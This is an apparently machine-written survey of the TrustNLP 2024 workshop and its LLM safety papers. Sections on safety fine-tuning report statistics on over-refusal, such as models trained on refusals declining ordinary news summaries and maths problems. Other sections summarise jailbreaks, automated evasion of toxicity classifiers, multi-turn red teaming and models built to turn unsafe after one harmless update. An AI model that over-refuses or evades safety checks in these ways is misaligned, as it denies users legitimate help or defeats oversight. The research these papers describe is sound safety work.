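# TrustNLP 2024: the workshop on trustworthy language processing in Mexico City and its papers on LLM safety

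## What the workshop was and how it was run

TrustNLP, the Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, is a yearly meeting of researchers who study how far people can rely on software that reads and writes human language. The fourth workshop took place in Mexico City on 21 June 2024, the last day of the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). The association (ACL) is the main learned society for natural language processing (NLP). The workshop has met alongside a major computational linguistics conference since it began in 2021. Its proceedings grew from fewer than ten papers in the first year to nearly forty by 2025, according to the counts in the ACL Anthology's *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)*.

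Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and a big conference usually sets aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller conferences on a single topic. A workshop's organisers write the call for papers, find reviewers, invite speakers and edit the volume, while the host conference provides the building and handles registration. NAACL's *Call for Affinity Group Workshops* gave the Hilton Mexico City Reforma as the location for the week. NAACL's *Workshops* page (2024) lists TrustNLP in a room called Alberto 4, as one of six one-day workshops on the Friday. The other five covered clinical text, computational social science, figurative language, human-computer interaction and the Indigenous languages of the Americas. People could attend TrustNLP in person or online.

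### What "trustworthy" covered

The organisers set out their aims in the preface to TrustNLP's *The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024). They begin with large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. They mention Claude 2.0, ChatGPT 4.0, the video generator Sora, and MedPaLM 2, a medical model from Google. They argue that the need for responsible development grows as such systems spread.

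The organisers name fairness, safety, privacy and transparency as aspects of trustworthiness, but do not define "trustworthy". They complain that efforts on these aspects have "often been siloed", so nobody understands well how one goal affects another. For example, fairness can conflict with privacy. To check whether a system treats groups of people equally, a researcher may need to know who belongs to which group, and collecting that information can expose the people the check is meant to help. The organisers of the 2023 edition had described the same tension in similar words on ACL's *workshop TrustNLP* page.

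The preface offers no evidence for the complaint, though it is easy to believe, and a one-day meeting can only partly address it. A few of the papers in Ovalle, Chang and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024) did take on more than one goal. One examines whether fairer models also rely on more plausible explanations, and another looks at fairness together with speed and accuracy.

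The organisers use a different list of topics to describe the accepted papers: fairness, robustness, factuality, privacy, explainability and model analysis. Safety is no longer on the list, although the volume contains several papers on attacks and harmful output. The organisers probably meant nothing by the omission, but it shows how loosely people used these labels in 2024, when the same paper could be classed under robustness or safety.

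Some narrower terms run through the papers:

- A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to get a harmful answer out of a model whose developers trained it to refuse.
- Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs on which a system fails, so that its developers can fix the failures. Jailbreaks are one thing red teamers look for.
- Safety fine-tuning is further training of a model, on examples or objectives meant to stop harmful outputs.
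- A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Online forums and chatbots use such classifiers as filters.
- A hallucination is output that is false, or that the source text in front of the model does not support.
- Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model puts 80% confidence on each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct.

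### Submissions and selection

The organisers received 44 submissions and accepted 40 (91%). Of those, 21 are archival papers, which appear in the official proceedings. The other 19 were non-archival, meaning that authors presented them at the workshop but did not publish them in the proceedings.

TrustNLP 2024 accepted 91% of submissions, so acceptance probably means little more than that reviewers thought a paper belonged at the workshop and saw nothing disqualifying in it. The large conferences in the field reject most submissions, so acceptance there is at least some evidence that a paper stood out. Plenty of good work still appears at workshops like this one, often early or small-scale work that researchers want to discuss, but readers have to judge each result by its experiments.

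The high acceptance rate makes the accepted papers a useful guide to what the field cared about that year. At most four submissions were dropped at review, so the accepted papers are close to a full record of what researchers submitted. The printed volume is a poorer record because it contains only about half of the accepted papers, and authors had a large say in which papers it included.

Searches turned up no copy of the 2024 call for papers, so the submission rules described here come from the calls for the next two editions (TrustNLP, 2025; TrustNLP, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*, 2026). The two calls agree on nearly everything. The contact address on the 2025 page still contained "trustnlp24naacl", which suggests that the organisers reused material from the year before, but some details may have differed in 2024.

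Authors taking the ordinary route submitted papers of eight pages, or four for short papers, with a limitations section and a broader impact statement. Review was double-blind, so the papers carried no names or affiliations. The only review criterion the organisers mention is relevance to the workshop's themes. If they used the same criterion in 2024, one would expect an acceptance rate of around 90%. Accepted papers went into the proceedings unless their authors asked otherwise.

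Authors could ask to keep a paper out of the workshop proceedings, either when they submitted it or after they had seen the reviews. The organisers explain that they offer this non-archival option to allow dual submission. Conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared in a proceedings, so the option helps authors who hope to publish the same paper at a larger venue. The workshop also took papers that were already accepted or under review elsewhere, but only as non-archival submissions. The organisers also invited papers from Findings, the companion volume for work that the host conference accepts outside its main programme.

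The fast track was for papers that already had reviews from one of the ACL's conferences or from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing pool those conferences share. In 2025 a paper qualified if its average score for either soundness or excitement was above 2.5; for 2026 the organisers raised the threshold to 2.75. Authors attached the old reviews in an appendix, with a short statement of what they had revised. The rule doesn't require the earlier venue to have accepted the paper, so in practice the track looks like a second chance for work that a bigger conference had scored decently but rejected. It was also quick, since in 2025 the organisers announced their decisions nine days after the fast-track deadline.

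Some of the 40 papers may have come through these routes already holding passing scores or a full acceptance from elsewhere, which would make the 91% acceptance rate a little less lax than it looks. The 2024 preface doesn't break the papers down by route, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Organisers and sponsor

Nine people organised TrustNLP 2024, and six of them list a tie to Amazon in its front matter. Ninareh Mehrabi, Jwala Dhamala, Anoop Kumar and Rahul Gupta worked at Amazon AGI Foundations. Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA and Aram Galstyan of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) were also Amazon visiting academics. The other three were Anaelia Ovalle of UCLA, Yang Trista Cao of the University of Maryland and Jieyu Zhao of USC. Amazon was also the sponsor, and the only company the organisers thank. They do not state how much it gave or what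 the money paid for.

Amazon builds language models and the workshop is a venue for research on what is wrong with them, so it is reasonable to ask whether their close tie shaped the programme. Reviewing offered hardly any opportunity for that, since at most four papers were turned away. The programme committee, which reviewed the papers, had 37 members. Only six list Amazon as their affiliation, including three organisers, and most of the rest came from universities. None of the four keynote speakers worked at Amazon.

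The organisers also published papers in the workshop's volume. Gupta co-wrote two of the 21 archival papers, both about reducing bias in models, and Mehrabi, Chang and Galstyan co-wrote one of those two. Organisers often publish at their own workshops. Blind review is the usual safeguard, but it is a weak one among colleagues who know each other's work.

Sponsorship seems to have followed the organisers when they changed jobs, so they most likely ask their own companies for support. By the time of the TrustNLP call for 2026, Mehrabi had moved to Meta and Kumar to Capital One, and Cao had joined Amazon. Those three companies were the sponsors listed in that call. A company that set out to buy influence over a research topic would presumably not wait until an organiser joined its staff. Sponsorship could still have a quieter influence on the choice of topics in the call or of invited speakers,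 but the published record doesn't show whether it does.

### The day and its speakers

The programme ran from 09:00 to 17:30. The four 40-minute keynotes took up most of the morning, with a virtual poster session over coffee in the middle. A 90-minute in-person poster session followed lunch. In this format, authors stand beside a printed summary of their paper and talk to whoever stops. The last main session lasted 80 minutes and was for best papers and "spotlight" papers that the organisers had picked for a talk.

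The proceedings list the keynote speakers' names and times but no titles or abstracts, and searches found a subject for only one of the four talks. The speakers' work from 2024 is much better documented and suggests why the organisers might have invited them, but it is little evidence of what they said.

Maria Pacheco spoke first. She was an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where she had started in 2023 after working as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft. A May 2024 news item on her website mentions the keynote but gives no title for it. Her field is neuro-symbolic NLP, which combines neural networks with explicit, structured knowledge such as logical rules, and she applies it to questions about language and society. Her publications include studies of moral framing in politicians' tweets and of the debate over Covid-19 vaccines. She was also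 NAACL's diversity and inclusion chair in 2024.

Ahmad Beirami, who worked at Google, came next. The notice for his February 2024 talk at USC, *Language Model Alignment*, places him at Google Research, while an undated biography, Google Research's *Ahmad Beirami*, places him at Google DeepMind. His subject was alignment, which here means producing answers with a higher reward without moving far from a base model's behaviour. The reward is a score that is higher when an answer is, say, safer. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. More elaborate methods train a new model π to maximise expected reward while keeping KL(π ‖ p) under a limit, where p is the base model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's output probabilities have drifted from p's. Without the limit, the new model can lose the abilities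 that made the base model useful. Beirami gave another talk titled *Language Model Alignment* at New York University in November 2024. He may have given a version of it in Mexico City, but no record confirms this.

Jieyu Zhao, the third speaker, was one of the nine organisers. She was an assistant professor at USC and had taken her doctorate at UCLA under Kai-Wei Chang, another organiser. Her page at the time (Zhao, 2023) lists her interest as the fairness of machine learning and NLP models. It includes a paper on social bias in how translation systems render people's names and another on whether a chatbot becomes more biased when it adopts a persona. Four months after the workshop, she spoke at Stanford about auditing models, reducing their biases and understanding how LLMs reach decisions, according to the abstract of *Building Accountable NLP Models for Social Good* (Zhao, 2024).

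Prasanna Sattigeri, a principal research scientist at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gave the last keynote. It is the only talk with a known subject. Sattigeri's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the topic as "LLM Governance and Alignment", which may not be the title. Sattigeri's 2024 papers deal with the calibration of LLMs, guardrails (filters that catch harmful inputs or outputs), and fitting a model to the regulations of a particular setting. Sattigeri also led IBM's work on Granite Guardian, a family of models that detect risky content.

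Two of the four speakers worked largely on controlling what models produce, and the other two on fairness or on language in society. The programme has a slot for "Best Paper Presentations", but the proceedings do not name any winners, and a search did not find any.

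## Papers on jailbreaks, red teaming and safety fine-tuning

The attacks in the 2024 volume target either safety classifiers or chat models. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a harmful text gets past it, and an attack on a chat model succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. An insult worded to get past a forum's filter won't necessarily make a chatbot misbehave, and a filter may easily detect a prompt that works on a chatbot. Training a model to resist attacks is a separate task, and a model that learns to refuse harmful requests tends to refuse some harmless ones too.

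### Getting past a safety classifier

Older adversarial attacks mostly swapped words in a text until a classifier mislabelled it. At TrustNLP 2024, Gao and colleagues refined this approach in attacks on the language model BERT, using reinforcement learning to keep the altered text close in meaning to the original.

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, set a harder task. A forum's filter learns from abuse that people have already labelled, and new sorts of abuse turn up later. They asked whether a program could find the new sorts first. They score a batch of machine-written toxic comments on two measures:

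- Adversarial success is the percentage of comments that the classifier wrongly passes as harmless.
- Dimensional diversity is the percentage that belong to a type of harm missing from the comments the program started with.

Suppose a program starts from insults and writes 100 toxic comments to supply a missing type, threats. Forty get past the classifier and fifteen contain a threat, but only three do both. Adversarial success is 40% and dimensional diversity is 15%, but only those three attacks are useful. The other 37 comments that got past the classifier are insults in politer words, which don't help train the classifier to detect threats. The other twelve threats are new but so blunt that the classifier already catches them.

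Lal and colleagues used CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that crowd workers had labelled for five types of toxicity: insults, identity attacks, obscenity, threats and sexually explicit remarks. They held out one type at a time and had several methods rewrite 25 comments that did not contain it. The target was the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a free service for screening comments. The methods could query the classifier but had no access to its internals.

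The simplest method replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to negate, shuffle or rephrase parts of a sentence. Lal and colleagues' own method, Discover-Adapt, prompts Google's PaLM 2 to name a type of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to fit it. The ranges below cover the five held-out types.

| Method | Adversarial success | Dimensional diversity | Both |
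|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2.0% |
| Polyjuice | 35.1–48.6% | 5.1–13.8% | 0–5.4% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6–32.4% | 14.0–26.0% | 1.2–5.0% |

Lal and colleagues say their best prompt-based method found successful attacks of an unseen type only 5% of the time. That figure is the best case, for identity attacks; Discover-Adapt's average over the five types is about 3%. They estimated the scores from samples of 50 comments, so 5% means two or three comments. The samples are too small to show which method is best, but all the methods did badly.

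The two goals also seem to conflict. With obscenity held out, 32.4% of Discover-Adapt's comments fooled the classifier and 17.6% were obscene. If the two properties were unrelated, nearly 6% of comments would have had both, but only 1.2% did. The overlap was below chance in all fifteen combinations of method and type. This is roughly as expected, since adding a threat or an obscenity makes a comment easier to spot.

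There are some reasons to distrust the exact figures. PaLM 2 was used to label each comment by type, and its labels matched human ones only 76% to 86% of the time when Lal and colleagues checked. The measure of adversarial success also assumes that a rewritten comment is still toxic, but Polyjuice can negate a sentence or delete part of it, so the classifier may have been right to let some comments through. And a held-out type, such as threats, was missing only from the 25 starting comments, while a commercial toxicity classifier had almost certainly been trained on threats already.

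Later work at the workshop mostly avoided the problem of finding new types of harm. In the *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (Cao, Das and colleagues, 2025), Krasnodębska and colleagues adapted a method called Rainbow Teaming to Polish and found clear gaps in safety between open models. The method generates test prompts by combining risk categories with attack styles, but someone has to write the list of categories first. Lal and colleagues had pointed out this limitation of Rainbow Teaming a year earlier.

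### Harmful answers from chat models

Upadhayay and Behzadan, also in Ovalle and colleagues' volume, reported that prompts mixing languages drew harmful answers from leading models of the time.

Later work also found models more vulnerable in languages other than English. Singhania and colleagues, in Cao and colleagues' 2025 volume, automated red teaming over whole conversations in several languages. The models they tested were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one. In other languages, the increase over a single English turn reached 195%. These increases are relative, so if 10 of 100 opening prompts in English produced unsafe answers, about 17 would do so after five English turns, and nearly 30 in the worst case in another language. A developer who tests only single English prompts will therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability.

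Whether a model complies also depends on the subject of the request. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' review of six years of the workshop, cites a 2026 paper by Zacharie Bugaud on models with downloadable weights. The models complied with 15% of requests about human trafficking and 86% of those about designing surveillance. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since plenty of surveillance is legal, but a single overall safety score can hide large differences between subjects.

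### Refusing harmful documents

A model that refuses to explain how to break into a building may still summarise a burglar's manual. Developers had trained models mainly to refuse short harmful questions, but in this case the instruction ("summarise this") is innocent and the harm is in the attached text. Filters that look for the strings of gibberish used in some jailbreaks don't help, because the manual is ordinary prose. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, tried to fix this problem by fine-tuning. Summarising the manual is arguably less serious than answering a harmful question directly, since the user already has the manual, though translating it could make it available to new readers.

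They collected 2,000 malicious documents averaging about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some came from earlier attacks on language models, and others from a dataset that people had labelled as harmful. Llama 2, a model from Meta, wrote a refusal for each one. Fu and colleagues then mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these refusals with 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, and trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the mixture. For a single task such as summarising, training raises

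L = Σ log p(y⁺ | x⁺) + Σ log p(y⁻ | a, x⁻).

In the first sum, x⁺ is a harmless request and y⁺ its proper answer. In the second, a is the task instruction, x⁻ a malicious document and y⁻ the refusal. The model therefore learns to make proper answers likely for harmless requests and refusals likely for malicious documents. In the mixed-task version, the second sum also runs over five instructions, each supplying a fifth of the refusals: summarise, translate, judge the sentiment, correct the capital letters, and predict the next sentence.

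The table gives results for models whose refusal training covered only summarisation. The harmful-document column shows whether they also refused when a harmful document came with one of the other four tasks. The last two columns show how often they still summarised harmless documents, either from the human-labelled safety dataset or from CNN and Daily Mail news.

| Model | Refusals in training | Harmful documents processed | Harmless documents summarised | News articles summarised |
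|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 100 | 86.8% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 1 | 500 | 57.5% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 1 | 1,000 | 46.5% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 1 | 2,000 | 22.0% | 62% | 28% |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 55.3% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 500 | 38.0% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 1,000 | 47.0% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 2,000 | 46.3% | 96% | 98% |

Llama 1 became safer mainly by refusing documents, harmful or not. After training on 2,000 refusals, it processed 22% of the harmful documents but summarised only 28% of ordinary news articles. Llama 2 kept nearly all its usefulness, but even at its best it processed 38% of the harmful documents, and training on more than 500 refusals made it worse.

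Fu and colleagues conclude that training on summarisation, which they had found to be the least protected task, best protects the other tasks. This holds for Llama 2 with 100 or more refusals, but for Llama 1 only with 2,000. With 500, summarisation was the worst of the five tasks to train Llama 1 on.

Mixed training helped most with correcting capital letters, the hardest task to defend. With 500 refusals, the share that Llama 2 processed fell from 75% to 30%. But mixed training also made Llama 1's over-refusal much worse, reducing the share of news articles the model would summarise from 82% to 29%.

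Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer a good explanation of why safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. A harmful training example contains plenty of harmless wording, and the model learns to associate all of it with refusal. The team removed the harmful part of harmful requests, so that a request about stealing papers from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused about 4% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and after training that also included harmless examples, it still refused 71%.

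They also used Alpaca as the harmless data, as Fu and colleagues had. The retrained Llama 3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems, up from none before. When they replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the cleaned-up wording, it refused 1%. The success rate of harmful prompts on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training. That looks like a worthwhile tradeoff, although the model still refused 59% of a harder set of harmless requests.

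The same mechanism would account for Llama 1's behaviour. Alpaca consists mostly of short requests, while Fu and colleagues' refusals all followed a document with a task attached, so a model could fit the training data fairly well by refusing any request that came with a document. If so, much of the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from the choice of harmless examples, and better data can shrink it but probably can't remove it. *SafeGrad* (2025) describes a conflict in training itself, where the weight changes that would make a model safer partly undo those that would make it better at a user's task. It removes the conflicting part of the update, which assumes that safety should take priority.

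### Flat minima

In *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tried to make safety training carry over to unseen abuse by changing how the model learns, since no dataset can include every insult or threat that users will type. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number measuring how badly it does on the training data. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which any small change raises the loss. It is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises fast.

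New data shift the loss slightly, so the weights are no longer exactly at the minimum. For example, with a single weight w, the sharp loss 50w² and the flat loss 0.5w² are both zero at w = 0. If new data move each minimum by 0.2, the sharp loss at w = 0 rises to 2 and the flat one to 0.02. A model at a flat minimum should therefore do better on abuse that differs somewhat from its training examples.

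The method, FlatGD, minimises

J = α·L_LM + β·L_S + λ·‖∇L_S‖₂.

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which keeps the replies fluent. L_S is a safety loss that falls as the model's word probabilities move towards those of a "clean" model and away from those of a model trained to be toxic. The last term is the length of the safety loss's gradient, which measures how steep that loss is at the current weights. The Greek letters set how much each part counts.

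The gradient is zero at any exact minimum, flat or sharp, so the penalty can only affect training before it reaches one. Near a sharp minimum the slope is steep and the penalty is large, which steers training elsewhere. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a well-known related method, minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. For small ρ that loss is roughly L + ρ‖∇L‖₂, so the two methods are nearly the same.

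Khalatbari and colleagues trained BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, on three sets of conversations. They tested it on two of those sets, BAD and prosocial dialogue. In BAD, people deliberately provoked a bot. A classifier estimated the probability that at least one of five replies was toxic.

| Training method | BAD | Prosocial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean replies only | 33.9% | 36.1% |
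| Cringe (contrasts good and bad replies) | 18.2% | 37.6% |
| Unlikelihood (makes bad replies less likely) | 20.3% | 40.0% |
| Safety loss without flatness | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| FlatGD | 5.1% | 3.8% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the flatness term, which cut toxic replies by about two thirds on BAD and by half on prosocial dialogue. Human judges compared 50 pairs of replies for each rival method and also found FlatGD's replies less toxic.

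This is decent evidence that the method reduces toxicity, but weak evidence for the explanation. The test conversations were new, but they came from the same three datasets used in training. Khalatbari and colleagues also do not measure how flat the final minimum was.

The evidence on usefulness is harder to interpret. FlatGD scores best on the paper's "trade-off factor", a weighted average of toxicity and a measure of fluency or variety, so a model can improve its score by becoming less toxic even as its replies get duller.

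Researchers still use sharpness-aware training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) enforces flatness only along the directions in a model's weights that matter for safety, on the grounds that flattening every direction restricts unrelated parts of the model and makes it less robust in new domains.

### Whether safety survives an update

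Fu et al. and Khalatbari et al. judged their models by their outputs, as nearly everyone does. Bakman, Yaldiz et al. (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of this kind of black-box testing can guarantee that a model will stay safe after further training.

A toy example shows how two models with identical outputs can respond very differently to the same training step. Each model outputs w₂·w₁·x. In one, both weights are 1; in the other, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Each then takes one training step of size 0.1 on an example with x = 1, where the loss rises with the output at a slope of 1. This lowers each weight by 0.1 times the other weight. The first model's output drops from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the second's drops from 1 to 9.99 × (−0.9), or about −9.

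The proof does the same with matrices. Two layers W₂W₁ give the same outputs as (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) for any invertible matrix A, but they respond differently to training. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, one can choose A so that a single training step on harmless data produces a chosen forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

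They also built language models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved on privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty after one harmless update. They trained the models to do this, so the result shows that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning may be more manageable, since *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of the loss in harmless fine-tuning to poor settings, such as the learning rate, that let a model drift far from its original weights. The proof matters most where someone might have tampered with a model, or where a company tests a model once and then keeps updating it.

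### A chatbot with a therapist

*Towards Healthy AI* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of a paper that appeared at the 2024 workshop, proposes correcting a chatbot's replies through simulated psychotherapy. Four copies of ChatGPT play a User, a Chatbot, a Therapist and a Critic. The User starts a conversation, and the Chatbot drafts a reply. The Therapist then discusses the draft with the Chatbot, which may revise it before sending. The Critic scores the conversation from 0 to 100 for manipulation, gaslighting and narcissism. A human moderator can step in, and the scores could in principle serve as rewards for further training.

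The test was a single conversation about hobbies with a Chatbot instructed to be a little narcissistic. The Critic gave the Chatbot's first draft 70 for manipulation, 50 for gaslighting and 90 for narcissism. It gave the revised reply zero on all three.

This example is weak evidence because Lin and colleagues planted the fault themselves, ran the example once, and used another copy of the same model as the judge. They didn't check whether simply asking for a less self-centred reply would have worked as well. The scores also look unreliable. In the first draft, the bot boasts about its many interests and then asks about the user's, which is a bit vain but not gaslighting. Lin and colleagues claim in the preprint to "demonstrate the effectiveness" of the framework, but in the abstract in Ovalle and colleagues' volume they say more cautiously that it "may mitigate" toxicity.

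Apart from the therapy, the idea is for a model to criticise and revise its own draft, which later papers tested properly. In Cao and colleagues' 2025 volume, Kim and Cho tested self-refinement as a defence against jailbreaks and found it the safest of the methods they compared that need no extra training. It worked even on models without safety training. Gupta and colleagues add that it may take several rounds, which uses time and computing power, and that it does not work for every model.

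In the same 2025 volume, Liu and colleagues studied whether language models can correct their own social stereotypes. Earlier work had reported that models with fewer than 22 billion parameters couldn't, but Liu and colleagues found that a model with 3.8 billion could if it had good safety training. Models of every size did badly when the instructions were unethical.

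## Papers on truthfulness and fairness

A language model can mislead people by saying something false, by adding a claim that its source does not support, or by expressing more confidence in its answers than its accuracy justifies. A detail in a summary that is missing from the article is unsupported even if it is true. If a model attaches 30% confidence to a wrong answer, the low number warns readers that the answer may be wrong.

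### Misplaced confidence

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked models to attach a confidence between 0 and 100% to each answer. They sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

NCE = Σ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − confₘ)

ECE is the expected calibration error, a standard measure, and NCE is the net calibration error, which Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced. N is the total number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the percentage of those that are right, and confₘ their average stated confidence. (The formulas as printed have the number of bins in place of N, but the reported scores only fit division by N.)

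If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, its ECE is 20 and its NCE is −20, where the minus sign means overconfidence. If it then gives another 100 answers at 50% confidence and again gets 70 right, the ECE over all 200 answers is still 20, but the NCE is zero because the two errors cancel. The NCE equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the answers are binned.

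Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran their tests in December 2023, with 100 examples per task. The models classified sentences as positive or negative, solved school maths problems, and labelled the names of people, places and organisations. Llama 2 and PaLM 2 could not do the last task from a single instruction, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
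|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 13.5 |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 3.6 |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | 91.0% | 80.6% | 13.4 |
| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0% | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Maths | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 99.8% | 7.2 |
| Maths | GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 99.8% | 74.8 |
| Maths | Llama 2 | 43.0% | 94.7% | 51.7 |
| Maths | PaLM 2 | 56.0% | 99.6% | 43.6 |
| Names | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 97.9% | 2.5 |
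| Names | GPT-3.5 | 82.7% | 95.5% | 12.7 |

Despite the paper's title, three of the four models were clearly underconfident about sentiment, and none was overconfident. Stated confidence seems to have depended on the type of task and hardly at all on how well the model did it. On maths, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both stated an average confidence of 99.8%, although GPT-4 got 93 problems right and GPT-3.5 got 25. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro wonder whether GPT-4 is better calibrated or just more accurate, and the figures in their table fit the second explanation better.

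The prompt for the maths problems told the models to answer without showing intermediate steps, which probably explains much of GPT-3.5's poor score. A well-calibrated model would still have lowered its confidence when it could not show its working. The problems also came from the dataset's training portion, so some models may have seen them before.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. It suggests that models imitate how people talk about confidence. That would fit the sentiment and maths results, since a number copied from human habits may have little to do with the model's chance of being right.

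Groot and Valdenegro-Toro built a dataset called Japanese Uncertain Scenes to test models that read images. It pairs 39 private photographs from Osaka, Tokyo, Kyoto and Hiroshima with questions chosen to be hard, such as how many birds are in a flock. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were about equally accurate (51.2% and 50.0%), but average confidence was 62.6% for GPT-4V and 88.4% for Gemini. On the bird question, GPT-4V gave no count and 0% confidence, while Gemini answered 100 with 80% confidence. GPT-4V also made confident errors, such as answering with 100% confidence that a picture of five octopuses showed one.

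The difference in ECE between the models (11.3 against 38.4) is large, though a difference of a few points would mean little with only 39 images. Asking for a range instead of a percentage did not help. For a photograph of 23 lamps, GPT-4V's 95% interval was 12 to 22 and Gemini's was 15 to 19, both too low.

### Detecting and preventing hallucinations

FactAlign (Rashad, Zahran and colleagues, in Ovalle and colleagues' volume) checks a text against its source one fact at a time. It turns both texts into knowledge graphs, which are sets of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). It then finds the source fact most similar to each claim by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with related meanings. A claim with no close match counts as a hallucination. A second model, trained to spot contradictions, sorts the hallucinations into two types.

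Suppose the source says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel prizes. A summary that gives her birthplace as Paris contradicts the source, which is an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary mentions her two daughters, it adds something the source lacks, which is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true. FactAlign therefore measures whether the source supports the summary, and it can catch falsehoods only to the extent that the source is correct and complete.

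Rashad and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.889 for finding hallucinations in biographies written by GPT-3, and 0.825 for sorting them by type in a set of news summaries. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations, with recall R, the share of hallucinations that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FactAlign's F1 score of 0.889 is about what a detector with precision and recall both at 0.89 would get, but F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. If 70% of the items were hallucinated, a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.82. So 0.889 is impressive only if hallucinations were much rarer than that. The practical advantages are clearer, since FactAlign needs no extra training and only one answer from the model.

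*KEA Explain* (2025) points out that matching single facts leaves the rest of the graph out of the comparison. If a source says that Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, the claim that she was born in Poland follows from the two facts together but may not match either one well. *KEA Explain* compares larger pieces of the graphs instead.

*FactSelfCheck* (2025) addresses the common case where there is no source to check an answer against. It asks the model the same question several times, extracts facts from every answer, and scores each fact in the original answer against those in the others. The method should work better on guesses, such as an invented date, than on misconceptions the model has thoroughly learned, because guesses tend to change from one answer to the next.

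Fang, Thomas and Zhu (2024), in *HGOT*, tried to prevent false answers by improving how a model looks things up. Take the question of whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born before the Eiffel Tower opened. The system works in four steps:

1. It searches the web with the whole question, and the model attempts an answer from the results.
2. The model splits the question into smaller ones (who was the architect, when was he born, when did the tower open) and notes which depend on which.
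3. The system takes the smaller questions in order, writing earlier answers into later questions, and splits them again if necessary.
4. It ranks all the passages it has collected, and the model answers the original question from the best ones.

The model produces several answers with reasoning, and the system holds a weighted vote. Each answer has the weight

ρ = α + β·REC + γ·PREC.

REC is citation recall, roughly the share of statements in the reasoning that the cited passages support. PREC is citation precision, roughly the share of citations that are relevant. In one tuning experiment, the best values were α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.4. Suppose three of five attempts agree on one answer and score 0.2 on both measures, while the other two agree on a different answer and score 0.9 on both. With these values, the majority answer gets 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 and the minority answer gets 2 × 0.92 = 1.84,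 so the minority answer wins. A well-cited answer based on an inaccurate web page would also win, because the measures don't test whether the cited passages are true.

Fang and colleagues report that their method, HGOT, achieves gains of up to 7% on FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify. That figure applies only to the 113 long claims, where the better version of HGOT got 54.9% right and the strongest rival 47.8%, a difference of eight claims. Over all 413 claims, the lead was about three points (61.5% against 58.4%). Every HGOT run used GPT-3.5.

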